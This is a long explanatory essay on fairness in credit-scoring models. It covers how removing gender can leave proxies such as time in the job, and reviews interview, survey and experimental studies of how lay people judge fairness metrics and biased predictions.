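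Suppose a bank's loan officers approved 90 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women, without considering how long anyone had been in their job. Eighty of the men and 20 of the women have had the same job for years. A developer removes gender from the data and trains a model on these decisions, with time in the job as the only feature. The officers approved 84 of the 100 people with long-held jobs (72 men and 12 women) and 66 of the 100 people in newer jobs (18 men and 48 women). If the model approves applicants whose predicted chance of approval is at least 70%, it approves everyone with a long-held job and no one else, so 80 men and 20 women get loans. The parity ratio falls from 0.67 under the officers to 0.25 under the model.

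Participants' tests give different verdicts on this model:

| Test | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Gender left out of training | passes |
| Gender has a weight of 0 | passes |
| Counterfactual fairness for gender | passes, since no decision changes |
| Consistency, if "similar" means the same time in the job | passes |
| Conditional statistical parity, comparing people with the same time in the job | passes |
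| Equal opportunity | fails: the model approves 80% of the men whom the officers approved and 20% of the women |
| Demographic parity | fails: 80% of men and 20% of women |
| Counterfactual fairness for time in the job | fails, since every decision changes |

In the 30-person study, 19 people applied a fairness test to gender. At least seven used a test that this model would fail, because the test compares approval rates for men and women with the same credit rating. Eight used counterfactual fairness, consistency or both, which the model would pass. Three more used conditional statistical parity, alone or in combination, which the model would pass if they compared people with the same length of employment, one of the four conditions the tool offered.

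In the 18-person study, the participant who required both counterfactual fairness and demographic parity would reject the model, while those who only excluded gender or set its weight to zero would accept it. People who wanted the model to use only financial facts would be no better protected if past discrimination had made those facts differ between men and women.

Testing features beyond the protected ones helps more. A participant who applied counterfactual fairness to employment would notice that every decision depends on employment. Some people saw connections between features themselves. One participant in the 30-person study compared time at an address to foreign-worker status, and said that judging people by time at an address "would be discriminating against immigrants".

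How much this matters depends on the data and the model. Among Luo and colleagues' applicants, length of employment could stand in for gender, because 56% of the men but only 27% of the women had been in their jobs for more than four years. Yet their model gave a good rating to similar shares of men (124 of 145, or 86%) and women (46 of 55, or 84%). *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2022) tested several kinds of model on German Credit. Most passed the fairness tests once gender was removed, but some highly non-linear models still failed, presumably because such models can combine features that reveal little about gender on their own. Passing is only weak evidence of fairness here, because a statistical test on 1,000 records can miss a moderate bias.

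*Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023) found that removing gender and race did not make decisions fairer, and that a model could still predict people's gender or race from the remaining features. In one data set, the researchers also removed features that correlated strongly with the sensitive ones. Some discrimination remained, and the models became less accurate.

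Removing every proxy would be impossible anyway. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that nearly every feature commonly used in predictive models correlates at least partly with a protected attribute, and that some of these features are legitimate grounds for a decision. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) quotes a narrower legal definition, under which proxy discrimination occurs when a feature is predictive because it correlates with the protected attribute. Time in the job meets that definition exactly at the invented bank, since the officers ignored it. At a real bank, a steady job probably also helps predict repayment in its own right, and it is hard to tell how much of its weight comes from that and how much from its correlation with the protected attribute.

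One method for separating the two resembles what some participants asked for. A participant in the 18-person study said that "gender should be passed [to AI], but it shouldn't contribute". This could mean fixing gender's weight at 0 during training, which is the same as leaving it out. It could also mean training the model with gender and then ignoring gender when scoring applicants, a method that Hurlin and colleagues attribute to Pope and Sydnor (2011). With the invented bank's data, the model would learn that gender explains the officers' decisions and that time in the job explains nothing. Ignoring gender afterwards would give all 200 applicants the same score. Including gender in the training data therefore makes a large difference, even though neither version uses it to score applicants.

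### When leaving gender out hurts women

Removing gender can also harm women when no other feature stands in for it. Suppose women repay more reliably than men with the same income and credit history. A model that can't tell them apart assigns both groups the average risk, which overestimates the risk of lending to women.

Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, found this pattern at an American online lending platform whose models left out race and gender. Among 79,251 loans made in 2019, the annual return was 9.1% on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men. The platform aimed for higher returns from riskier borrowers, and men defaulted more, so loans to men should have earned at least as much if it had priced risk correctly. The researchers inferred that women were paying too much. Because the platform withheld its risk scores, the researchers trained a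 model on the same features, again without race and gender. It overestimated the risk of women and underestimated that of Black borrowers. Adding race and gender would correct both errors, but Coots and colleagues say it would break US fair-lending law.

The data cover interest rates on loans that people received, and the researchers had to guess each borrower's gender from their first name. But a model that overestimates women's risk would also refuse some women who should get loans. *Protecting the Protected Group* describes a more extreme case, in which a feature means different things in the two groups. A bank that must ignore group membership then cannot tell good borrowers from bad ones and finds lending too risky, which leaves the bank and both groups worse off.

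Many participants believed that gender has nothing to do with repayment and that a lender should judge people only on their ability to repay. If gender does help to predict repayment, a lender cannot act on both beliefs. Participants did not face this choice in either study. Someone who considers it degrading to be scored as a woman could still want gender left out after learning that women would pay more as a result, while someone who objected only because gender seemed irrelevant might change their mind.

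### Who took part

Both studies recruited through a university and social media and met people in person. In the 30-person study, 27 participants were under 40 and 29 had a degree. The 18 people in the other study had an average age of 31, and five of them worked in computing or IT, though none had AI training. Participants came from many countries, and about half of the 30 and two thirds of the 18 had applied for or received a loan. But the studies provide little evidence about older or less educated borrowers, or about people whom lenders regularly turn down.

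A researcher was present throughout to explain the tools and metrics, which helped people understand them. The 18 participants averaged 89 out of 100 on a quiz about fairness concepts afterwards, and they rated their overall workload low, at an average of 7 on a scale from 0 to 21. In the 30-person study, though, nine people said the metrics took considerable time and effort to understand. Participants rated the tool's usability at 62 out of 100, below the usual benchmark of 68, mainly because they felt they would need support to use it. People working alone online might make simpler choices or misunderstand more of what they chose.

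The explanations probably also shaped the answers. Of the 29 outcome criteria in the 18-person study, 23 used the metrics on the cards, alone or in combination. The researchers asked people for their notions of fairness before showing the cards, so comparing each person's first answer with their final criterion would show how much the cards influenced them. The paper makes this comparison for a few people but does not report how many changed their minds.

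The data are also half a century old. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the data set, the loans date from 1973 to 1975, and the sample deliberately includes a much higher share of bad credits than the bank had. The same page reports severe errors in the coding of the widely used version, which both studies cite. Participants who studied individual applicants on screen may therefore have been reasoning from incorrect information.

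## Surveys that ask people to choose between fairness rules

In the interviews, participants had nearly two hours and a researcher beside them. Surveys reach hundreds or thousands of people for a few minutes each, so their questions have to be simpler. Participants read a short scenario and rate several possible decisions, or pick one of two, and the researcher works out which fairness rule best fits the answers. Participants don't have to learn a metric, but several rules can fit the same answer.

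Researchers recruited participants for most of these surveys through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They mainly looked for workers with a good record on the site or a US address. They did not screen out people with AI training, so some participants may have had it, though most probably did not.

### Dividing $50,000 between two applicants

In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2020) tested how people judge three fairness rules from computer science when they are applied to loans. In their scenario, a loan officer has $50,000 to divide between two applicants, and participants know only each applicant's repayment rate. In March 2018, 200 Mechanical Turk workers each saw one of four pairs of rates and rated the fairness of giving all the money to the applicant with the higher rate, splitting it equally, and dividing it in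 proportion to the rates.

The first rule is to treat similar people similarly. Formally, the difference between what two people get may not exceed the difference between the people:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here *d* measures how much applicants x and y differ in ways that matter for the loan, M(x) is the treatment x receives, and D measures how much two treatments differ. The second rule, meritocratic fairness, forbids favouring a worse applicant over a better one. The third, calibrated fairness, divides the money in proportion to merit, so if two applicants have repayment rates r₁ and r₂, the first gets r₁ ÷ (r₁ + r₂) of the total. This rule is different from the group metric called calibration.

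Meritocratic fairness allows all three divisions, since the better payer never gets less than the other applicant. The rule of treating similar people similarly always allows the equal split. It also allows the other two if the applicants count as different enough. Calibrated fairness allows only the proportional split. Saxena and colleagues therefore expected people who favoured the meritocratic rule to rate all three about equally, and people who favoured calibrated fairness to prefer the proportional split.

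| Repayment rates | Proportional split | Significant differences in fairness ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 55% / 50% | $26,190 / $23,810 | proportional and equal both above all-to-one |
| 70% / 40% | $31,818 / $18,182 | proportional above both others |
| 90% / 10% | $45,000 / $5,000 | proportional and all-to-one both above equal |
| 100% / 20% | $41,667 / $8,333 | proportional above equal |

The proportional split never lost a comparison, and Saxena and colleagues conclude that people broadly prefer calibrated fairness. But the proportional split always lies between the other two, so anyone who likes a compromise would also choose it. In the comparisons it did not win, it often gave each person nearly the same amount as another option. At 55/50, it differs from the equal split by only $1,190 per person. With about 50 people per pairing, the survey could also have been too small to detect moderate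 differences.

The researchers also simplified the rule. The original version divides the money according to how often one applicant would repay when the other would not. If the two repay independently, the 100/20 pair gives chances of 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 for the better payer and 0.2 × 0 = 0 for the other. The better payer gets all $50,000, a division that Saxena and colleagues treat as forbidden by calibrated fairness. For the 90/10 pair, the original rule gives $49,390 and $610. Participants who preferred the proportional split were supporting the simpler version, which gives the worse payer much more.

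The task also differs from most lending because a bank rarely has to divide a fixed sum between two people. If a bank earned 100 on a good loan and lost 900 on a bad one, as in the earlier example, only the applicant with a 100% repayment rate would be worth lending to. People who would split the money in the survey might still accept a bank's refusal to lend to someone with a 40% repayment rate.

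### What changed when people saw race or gender

In April 2018, Saxena and colleagues repeated the survey with 1,800 new participants, who also learned that one applicant was Black and the other white. Both applicants were men, and the survey randomly assigned one of them the higher repayment rate.

| | White applicant repays more | Black applicant repays more |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional rated fairer than all-to-one | all four pairings | 55/50 and 70/40 only |
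| Equal rated fairer than all-to-one | 55/50 and 70/40 | 55/50 only |
| All-to-one rated fairer than equal | no pairing | 90/10 and 100/20 |

Participants were more comfortable giving everything to the better payer when that person was Black. A third survey in early 2019, also with 1,800 people, compared a white man and a white woman. The results were almost the same, with the woman in the Black applicant's place, except that people still rated the proportional split fairer than giving her everything when the repayment rates were 90% and 10%.

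The researchers read this as support for affirmative action. But participants may simply have disliked leaving a Black applicant or a woman with nothing, which is what happens when the white man gets all the money. None of the options gave the worse payer more than half the money, so the survey could not show whether people would favour a Black applicant with a lower repayment rate. The researchers also describe the effect of race by listing which comparisons reached significance, but a comparison can be significant for one version and not for the other even when the ratings differ little.

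None of the three rules allows race or gender to matter once the repayment rates are known. But participants' average judgements changed when only the applicants' race changed. Counterfactual fairness forbids a model to do this, and it was the test people chose most often in the interviews. Someone can want a model to ignore race and still react to race when a survey mentions it, particularly when the only other fact given is a repayment rate.

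### Inferring a metric from twenty answers

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, looked for the group fairness metric that best matched each person's judgements. They used two scenarios, predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime and predicting whether a patient will develop skin cancer, with 100 Mechanical Turk participants in each. The study did not cover loans.

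Each question showed ten invented people with their race, gender and actual outcome, such as whether they reoffended. It also showed what two algorithms with the same overall accuracy had predicted for them. Participants chose the algorithm they considered more discriminatory and explained their choice in a text box. They answered at most 20 questions from a pool of 9,262.

The researchers considered four explanations for a person's answers:

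- **Demographic parity:** the algorithm should predict the outcome equally often in every group.
- **Error parity:** it should be wrong equally often in every group.
- **False discovery parity:** among those for whom it predicts the outcome, the share of wrong predictions should be the same in every group.
- **False negative parity:** among those who do have the outcome, it should miss the same share in every group.

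For each explanation, they calculated how unequal each algorithm was. If *b* is a group's rate on the metric, μ the average rate and N the number of groups, then

inequality = (1 ÷ 2N) × sum over groups of ((*b* ÷ μ)² − 1)

They assumed that people usually, but not always, pick the algorithm that is more unequal by their own metric:

chance of picking algorithm 1 = e^(inequality of 1) ÷ (e^(inequality of 1) + e^(inequality of 2))

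Suppose there are four groups, one for each combination of race and gender. Algorithm 1 predicts new crimes only for Black women, and algorithm 2 predicts them equally often in all four groups. Under demographic parity, algorithm 1 has an inequality of 1.5 and algorithm 2 has an inequality of 0, so a person who follows that metric should pick algorithm 1 as less fair 82% of the time. If the two algorithms have the same inequality on each of the other three metrics, someone who follows one of those would pick algorithm 1 50% of the time.

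Each explanation starts with a probability of 25%. If the participant picks algorithm 1, the probability of demographic parity rises to 0.82 × 0.25 ÷ (0.82 × 0.25 + 0.50 × 0.75), or 35%. After six such answers in a row, the probability would be above 80%, the level at which Srivastava and colleagues counted a participant as matched.

The procedure is adaptive, meaning each question depends on the previous answers. It adds up the squares of the four probabilities, which gives 0.25 when all four are equal and 1 when one is certain. It then asks the question that should raise this total the most. In simulations, identifying a person's metric took at least 600 answers with random questions and about 20 with the adaptive procedure.

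| Best match | Crime | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 80% | 73% |
| Error parity | 0% | 3% |
| False discovery parity | 2% | 0% |
| False negative parity | 4% | 0% |
| No clear match | 14% | 24% |

The researchers had preregistered the prediction that most people would want equal false negative or false positive rates for crime and equal accuracy for medicine. Instead, demographic parity was the most common match among men and women (79% and 78% in the crime scenario) and among liberals and conservatives (80% and 74%). Random clicking does not explain the result, because simulated participants who answered at random rarely matched demographic parity.

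### How firm the match is

Srivastava and colleagues assumed that at least one of their metrics described human judgement well, and their procedure can find only the best match on its list. In a second run, with 50 people per scenario, they removed demographic parity and added two more metrics. About half of the participants no longer matched any metric. This is further evidence for demographic parity, as the researchers say, but the other half did match another metric. In the crime scenario, 32% matched equal false positive rates and 18% matched equal false negative rates. With a different list, the study could have reported that people care about equal errors.

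A smaller check had 20 people per scenario. They chose their explanation from menus that showed how unequal the algorithms were on each metric, so they didn't have to calculate this themselves. For crime, 17 of the 20 matched demographic parity. For skin cancer, only 9 (45%) did, although the paper counts this as part of a majority.

The skin-cancer result seems the least likely to reflect a considered preference. Participants had read in the introduction that people with a certain skin tone may be more likely to develop skin cancer. If so, an algorithm that predicts cancer equally often in every group must raise false alarms in one group or miss cases in another. It seems unlikely that three quarters of the participants would want that for their own screening. They may have just compared the colours on the screen, which is much quicker than checking each prediction against the true outcome.

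The researchers list other limitations. Participants had nothing at stake, and the wording could have influenced them. Every pair of algorithms was equally accurate, so the main experiment could not show how people weigh accuracy against equality. The sample was also younger and more liberal than the US population, with 74% describing themselves as liberal.

They did ask about accuracy in a separate survey, which offered three algorithms:

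| Accuracy overall | For women | For men |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 89% | 99% |
| 91% | 90% | 92% |
| 86% | 86% | 86% |

People care more about overall accuracy when an algorithm screens for skin cancer than when it predicts how severe a case of flu will be, and more when it decides prison time than when it decides bail. The most equal option here makes more mistakes for both men and women than the middle one, so people who choose it are putting equality ahead of accuracy.

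### Which facts are fair to use

Other surveys ask about procedural fairness by having people rate how fair it is for a model to use each piece of information. Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed 576 Americans in autumn 2017 about COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. Respondents were 196 experienced Mechanical Turk workers and 380 people recruited through a survey firm to approximate the US population. They rated how fair it was to use ten kinds of information in bail decisions.

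Among the Mechanical Turk workers, 95% thought it fair to use the current charges, and 94% thought it fair to use the defendant's criminal record. Far fewer approved of using education and behaviour at school (21%) or the criminal records of family and friends (26%). The workers were almost evenly split on personality, which 46% called fair and 44% unfair. A majority rejected five of the ten features, none of which is a protected attribute.

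The researchers then tried to explain the disagreement. They asked the same people whether each feature had eight properties:

- it is reliable to assess;
- it is relevant to the decision;
- it is private;
- a person can change it by choice;
- it can cause the outcome, here breaching bail;
- using it can trap people in a vicious cycle;
- using it can harm groups that the law protects;
- membership of such a group can cause it.

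A single logistic regression using only these answers correctly predicted 88% of the time whether a person in the Mechanical Turk sample would call a feature fair. Always guessing "fair", with neutral answers counted as fair, would have been right 57% of the time. Relevance had by far the strongest effect. Each extra point on its seven-point scale multiplied the odds of a "fair" rating by about 2.5. Harm to protected groups and dependence on group membership, the two properties closest to discrimination, had no significant effect.

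Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that people reason alike about fairness but disagree about the facts. For example, two people may both think it wrong to use information unrelated to crime but disagree about whether school grades are related to it. If they are right, evidence could settle part of the dispute. But "relevant" can also mean "appropriate to consider", which is close to meaning "fair to use".

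### Loans compared with five other decisions

Albach's (2021) master's thesis at the University of Alberta, *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains*, examined the ambiguity of "relevant" and whether the bail results apply to other types of decisions. Albach surveyed 2,157 Mechanical Turk workers between November 2019 and June 2020 about bail, child protection, hospital care, insurance rates, loans and unemployment aid. The first main survey had 485 people, or about 80 per type of decision.

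Albach measured agreement by sorting ratings into unfair, neutral and fair. If *p* is the share of people in each category, then

agreement = 1 − (−sum of *p* log₂ *p*) ÷ log₂ 3

The score is 1 if everyone gives the same kind of answer and 0 if people split equally among the three kinds. A 90/5/5 split scores 0.64, and a 50/40/10 split scores 0.14.

| Loan feature | Agreement on fairness |
|---|---|
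| Income | 0.90 |
| Employment status | 0.75 |
| Credit history | 0.73 |
| Loan amount | 0.72 |
| Gender | 0.57 |
| Value of property owned | 0.39 |
| Age | 0.20 |
| Education | 0.13 |
| Number of dependents | 0.09 |
| Marital and family status | 0.08 |

Participants agreed more about loans than about anything else in the study. Only ten of the 56 features had an agreement score above 0.5, and five of those were loan features. Albach suggests this is because several loan features relate directly to money. The score does not show what people agreed on, but presumably they agreed that a lender may use income and may not use gender.

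The low scores for age, dependents and marital status help explain some odd results in the Home Credit study, where participants who reweighted features raised the weights on age and marital status, although both are protected attributes. If people are divided about whether a lender may use these facts, there is less reason to treat those changes as mistakes.

The eight properties correctly predicted judgements about loan features 87.6% of the time, compared with 77.7% for unemployment aid. Part of this difference is probably because people agreed more about loans, and near-unanimous answers are easier to predict. Models trained on one of the other five decisions and tested on loans were right 86.4% of the time on average. People therefore seem to apply similar standards to the use of income in lending and of criminal records in bail decisions.

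Relevance alone predicted fairness ratings about as well as all eight properties together. To find out what people meant by "relevant", Albach ran a second survey of 585 people that replaced relevance with a statement that the feature would increase the accuracy of decisions. In most domains, this property also predicted the ratings better than any combination of the others. But the full set of properties predicted them a little less well than before in every domain except hospital care, which suggests that some people in the first survey had taken "relevant" to mean "fair".

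If people call a feature fair largely because they think it makes decisions more accurate, then correctness is one of their reasons for calling a procedure fair. This matters to the argument about whether people who mark decisions as unfair are judging fairness or correctness. But the causation could also run the other way, since someone who dislikes the use of family status may for that reason doubt that it predicts anything. An earlier experiment on crime prediction, which Albach describes, gives some evidence about cause. People rated features as slightly fairer to use after the researchers told them that the features improved accuracy, and as notably less fair after learning that the features made Black people more likely to get a high risk score.

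### Choosing who gets a service

Asking people to rate a feature by itself encourages them to give the answer they think they ought to give. In a conjoint survey, participants instead choose between two invented people whose characteristics the researchers set at random. This lets the researchers compare how often participants choose 70-year-olds and 20-year-olds, for example, and attribute the difference to age.

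Hannan, Chen and Joseph (2021), in *Who Gets What, According to Whom?*, used this method with 747 Mechanical Turk workers, each of whom made ten choices. The researchers varied the service at stake (such as affordable housing or a Covid medication), whether participants gave it or took it away, and whether the question mentioned fairness.

Participants' judgments depended heavily on the service. They took a person's upbringing into account for affordable housing but not for Covid medication. They favoured old people over young ones for palliative care and did the reverse for life-saving treatment. The wording of the question rarely mattered, and only when the stakes were low. This is some evidence that the results of fairness surveys do not depend wholly on whether they use the word "fairness". But the survey did not include loans, and because preferences about age reversed between services,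 findings about crime or medicine may not carry over to credit.

Hannan and colleagues found that participants almost always ignored race when the profile stated it, but their choices still disadvantaged Black people through facts connected with the criminal justice system. The loan models in the earlier sections had the same problem with proxies, and here it appears in the judgement of people whom researchers might ask to correct a model. Race did affect ratings in the study by Saxena and colleagues, possibly because it was almost the only fact given about each person in that loan survey, whereas it was one of many in the conjoint survey.

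### When the groups differ in risk

Group metrics are hard to interpret when groups have different levels of risk, a problem researchers call infra-marginality. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose chance of repaying is above 90%. Most approved applicants in group A have a 99% chance and most in group B have a 92% chance. About 1% of the loans in A and 8% of those in B will fail, although the lender applied the same cut-off to both. The failure rates differ because most approved applicants in A are further above the cut-off than those in B. A biased lender would treat applicants near the cut-off differently depending on their group.

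Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, examined whether such differences change what people consider fair. Their participants were not lay users. The researchers recruited through a university's computing department, graduate dormitories and LinkedIn groups on data science, and 52 of the 85 final participants rated their knowledge of machine learning above the middle of the scale. Of the 380 people who began the survey in the winter of 2023–24, 186 did not finish, and the researchers excluded another 109 for answering too quickly, inconsistently or with almost no variation.

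The 28 questions described a system that detects cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". Participants learned how accurate a model was when trained on each race separately, and how much data there was for each. They then rated three final systems for fairness. If the separate models were right 88% of the time for A and 78% for B, the choices were:

| Final system | Accuracy for A | Accuracy for B |
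|---|---|---|
| Both at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
| Both at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Each at its own level | 88% | 78% |

When the separate models were equally accurate, people preferred systems that worked equally well for both races. When the accuracies differed by 10 points, people gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the gap. They rated it significantly above the average system, but its lead over the system at the higher level was less certain. The preference for keeping the gap was clearest when the race with more data had the lower accuracy, because a lack of data could not explain the gap in that case.

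Tong and colleagues conclude that people accept unequal results if they think the difference is legitimate. But the first system is as good for group A as the third and better for group B, so it is hard to see what would make it less fair. Participants with technical knowledge may have doubted that such a system was possible, or treated the original figures as what each group was due. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants anchored on the original figures.

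The researchers say that creditworthiness could replace cancer in the scenario, but patients of both races want an accurate diagnosis, whereas a borrower wants approval even if the model would be right to refuse. The study also varied accuracy, not the share of people who receive something, so it provides no direct evidence about demographic parity in lending.

### Why surveys and interviews disagree about demographic parity

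In a study of 30 people by Luo and colleagues, nobody used demographic parity alone for any of 128 pairs of a feature and a test. Srivastava and colleagues found that demographic parity matched most of their participants' views of fairness. The two studies differ in almost every way that could affect this result.

| | Srivastava and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | crime and skin-cancer risk | loans |
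| Information about each person | race, gender, true outcome | 20 features, recorded credit rating |
| Question | which of two algorithms is more discriminatory? | which test suits each feature? |
| Who identified the metric | the researchers' procedure | the participant |
| Choice of metrics | four, all comparing groups | eight, including counterfactual fairness and consistency, or a custom test |

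The credit ratings on the interviewees' screens can't fully explain the difference, because participants in the crime and cancer survey could also see the true outcomes. But the survey participants saw nothing else that might justify treating people differently. In the loan study, a participant who noticed that the model approved fewer foreign workers could check those applicants' savings or credit history.

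The survey may also have counted people with other views as supporters of demographic parity. For example, a participant who believes in counterfactual fairness might see an algorithm that predicts new crimes only for Black women and suspect that it uses race and gender. The participant cannot test this by changing someone's race, so the gap in predictions is the best available evidence. If the participant then marks the algorithm as discriminatory, the procedure would raise its estimate of the probability that they support demographic parity, because counterfactual fairness is not one of the rules it considers.

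Equal opportunity, which made up 20 of the 128 choices in the interviews, was also missing from the main crime survey. In crime prediction, it means that people who would not reoffend have the same chance of being predicted low-risk, which requires equal false positive rates across groups. The researchers included that metric only in the run without demographic parity, where it was the most common match.

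Neither method directly shows what people want, because inferred preferences depend on the researchers' list and their model of how people answer, while stated preferences depend on the explanations people get. *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020) warns that people may not understand, or agree with, a technical notion of fairness.

The interviews are more relevant to lending than the surveys, because they used loan applications and offered more of the notions of fairness that people hold. The only survey in this section that asked people to choose between rules for loans, by Saxena and colleagues, compared rules for individuals and did not include demographic parity. A fairer comparison would give the same people both the interview and survey tasks, using the same loan applications, and include pairs of models where equal approval rates favor one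 model and equal treatment of similar applicants favors the other.

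## Experiments on whether people notice bias and what sways them

Participants in the study by Nakao and colleagues marked foreigners' applications as unfair more often than citizens', but the foreign applicants may also have differed from citizens in ways unrelated to the model's bias. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers either build in the bias themselves or change only what people read about the model, then randomly assign participants to the versions. If the ratings differ between versions, the researchers' change is the likely cause.

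The experiments below ran online, with participants recruited through Mechanical Turk or Prolific, a similar website. Most researchers selected participants by country, language or record on the site, so a few participants may have had AI training.

### A model that fails every Black man

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built an indefensible model to predict whether law graduates will pass the bar exam, which they must do to practise law in the US. The model predicts that all Black men will fail and everyone else will pass. It is right 93.7% of the time because most candidates pass, but predicting that everyone passes would be right 94.8% of the time.

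"Trust junk" is a term for displays that make people trust a model without telling them anything useful about it. To test its effect, the researchers showed 83 people the same eight candidates and predictions with different amounts of information:

- **Basic (28 people):** the candidate's profile, the prediction, and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the system.
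- **Middle (27 people):** the same, plus figures on the model's accuracy.
- **Full (28 people):** all of this, plus charts comparing the candidate's scores with other people's, and three similar candidates with their real exam results.

All the information was true, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender. Showing similar candidates even helped hide this, because participants saw those people's actual exam results and not what the model would have predicted for them.

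Participants predicted whether each candidate would pass. The full group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. The full group also trusted the model more than the basic group did (25.3 against 16.8 on the researchers' scale). The middle group saw the same accuracy figures as the full group, so the charts and similar candidates probably account for much of the extra agreement.

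The results on fairness are less clear. The group given the basic version rated the model's racial fairness 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 7. The groups given the middle and fullest versions, which contained more information, both rated it 4.8. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between the groups.

Many people missed the problem even without the extra charts. In the basic group, 12 of 28 wrote about a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the other groups. Of all 83 participants, three came close to naming the facts the model relied on, and none got them fully right. The task may have contributed, because people busy predicting exam results aren't necessarily looking for discrimination. Seeing only eight candidates also gives them little chance to spot a pattern.

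### The same mistakes from a model and from an analyst

*People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) used loan predictions and made the bias easier to see. Its 179 participants, all experienced Mechanical Turk workers in the US, assessed predictions about ten applicants from a corrected version of the German Credit dataset. The researchers had reassigned each person's gender by coin toss, so that men and women in the data repaid equally often.

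Each participant saw predictions for ten loan applicants, eight of whom had repaid. Four of those eight were wrongly predicted to default. In the biased version, all four were women. All five women in that version were predicted to default, and every prediction about a man was correct. In the unbiased version, two of the four were men and two were women. Some participants read that a "statistical model" had made the predictions and others that a "credit analyst" had. After each prediction, participants learned whether the applicant had repaid, then rated the prediction on five-point scales.

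People rated the model as less fair than the analyst, although the two made identical predictions. The difference in the final ratings was fairly small, at 0.33 standard deviations. People also thought the model was less accurate (0.27) and harder to understand (0.41). The model and the analyst had similar ratings until the first mistake, after which the model's ratings were lower.

When the mistakes fell on women, the model's fairness rating dropped 0.43 standard deviations more than the analyst's. When the mistakes fell equally on men and women, the differences across the four questions ranged from 0.11 to 0.35, and none was significant. Mistakenly refusing one woman does not establish a pattern, so if participants were reacting to bias, they must have based some of these ratings on later cases, although Mok and colleagues present the result as the reaction to a single biased error.

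People were lenient with the biased analyst. They rated the biased analyst about the same as the unbiased model. After the first error, they rated the biased analyst slightly better than the unbiased one, although this difference could be chance. Of the written comments the researchers could classify, 8 of 34 about the model mentioned unfairness, compared with 4 of 44 about the analyst. One person called the model "pretty sexist". Two people who had watched the analyst turn down every woman called the analyst fair, and one person who suspected the analyst of bias had seen the unbiased version.

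Mok and colleagues speculate that people expect humans to be biased and hold machines to a higher standard. Participants may also have imagined that an analyst had reasons they weren't shown. Either way, a bank might get its model's decisions rated as fairer just by attributing them to a member of staff.

### Explanations that expose the bias

An early experiment suggests that people notice bias more readily when the explanation states the relevant fact. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked 160 Mechanical Turk workers in 2018 to judge predictions about whether defendants would reoffend. Half saw predictions from a model trained on the original COMPAS data, and half saw predictions from one trained on data the researchers had altered to reduce racial bias. Each participant got one of four kinds of explanation.

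| Explanation | What it tells people |
|---|---|
| Input influence | how strongly each fact counts for or against a defendant |
| Demographic | how often people in each category had the predicted outcome |
| Sensitivity | which change to this defendant's details would reverse the prediction |
| Case-based | what happened to people with the same or similar details |

Each participant judged six defendants. For two of them, changing only the defendant's race would have reversed the prediction, so the model failed the simple test of counterfactual fairness. Participants rated these predictions as clearly less fair, which was the strongest effect in the experiment. They also rated the model trained on the altered data as fairer.

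Participants distinguished the race-dependent predictions from the others better with the sensitivity and case-based explanations, which concern one defendant, than with the two that describe the whole model. Sensitivity explanations worked best because participants could read in them that a Black defendant would have got the opposite prediction if he had been white. But this lowered fairness ratings only among people who thought using race was unfair. About a third of participants considered using race neutral or fair, and they did not rate the model trained on the original data as less fair.

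The result for sensitivity explanations is tentative. In their first analysis, Dodge and colleagues found no sign that these explanations were especially good at exposing bias in the original model (p = 0.66). The effect appeared (p = 0.03) only after they added participants' attitudes to the analysis. They also treated those attitudes as prior views but measured them after the six judgements, so the cases people had just seen may have influenced them.

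In the bar exam experiment, a single sentence saying that a candidate would have passed if he had been white would have exposed the model's bias better than all the accurate charts. The people who tested counterfactual fairness in the interviews with Luo and colleagues had this kind of information.

### Text or a scatterplot

The format of the information also affects people's judgments. Surveys about which facts a model should use usually give people a short description of each fact. In *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) instead showed people data about each fact, either as a text summary or as a scatterplot. The analysis covered 75 Americans, who judged five facts for a lending model and five for a model predicting reoffending. They said whether the model should include each fact and rated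 the fairness of including it from 0 to 100.

Participants were less willing to include facts about lending than facts about reoffending. The effect of presenting a fact as text rather than as a scatterplot depended on the fact. In the researchers' regression, the odds that someone would include age in the lending model were 0.44 times as high with text as with a scatterplot, while the odds for loan amount were about 2.2 times as high. If half of the people who saw a scatterplot had included each fact, about 31% of those who read the text would have included age and 68% would have included loan amount.

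A survey using text could find that people object to the use of age, while one using scatterplots might find much less objection. Neither format is clearly better. Several people who saw scatterplots split by whether borrowers had repaid found them difficult to read. The lending data also contained no ages, so the researchers created them by rescaling people's incomes. Any link between age and repayment was therefore really a link between income and repayment.

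The ratings also depended on who was answering. Women gave the facts an average fairness rating of 52.9, compared with 65.3 from men. People with more education and those who were better at reading graphs also gave lower ratings. A lender that tests a model only on men may therefore get a more favourable verdict than it would from women.

### Reasons, appeals and a human check

The experiments so far changed what people knew about a model. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, also changed the bank's procedure. Their 267 participants read about Kim, who had applied online for a loan and been refused. There were 24 versions of the story, which varied in four ways:

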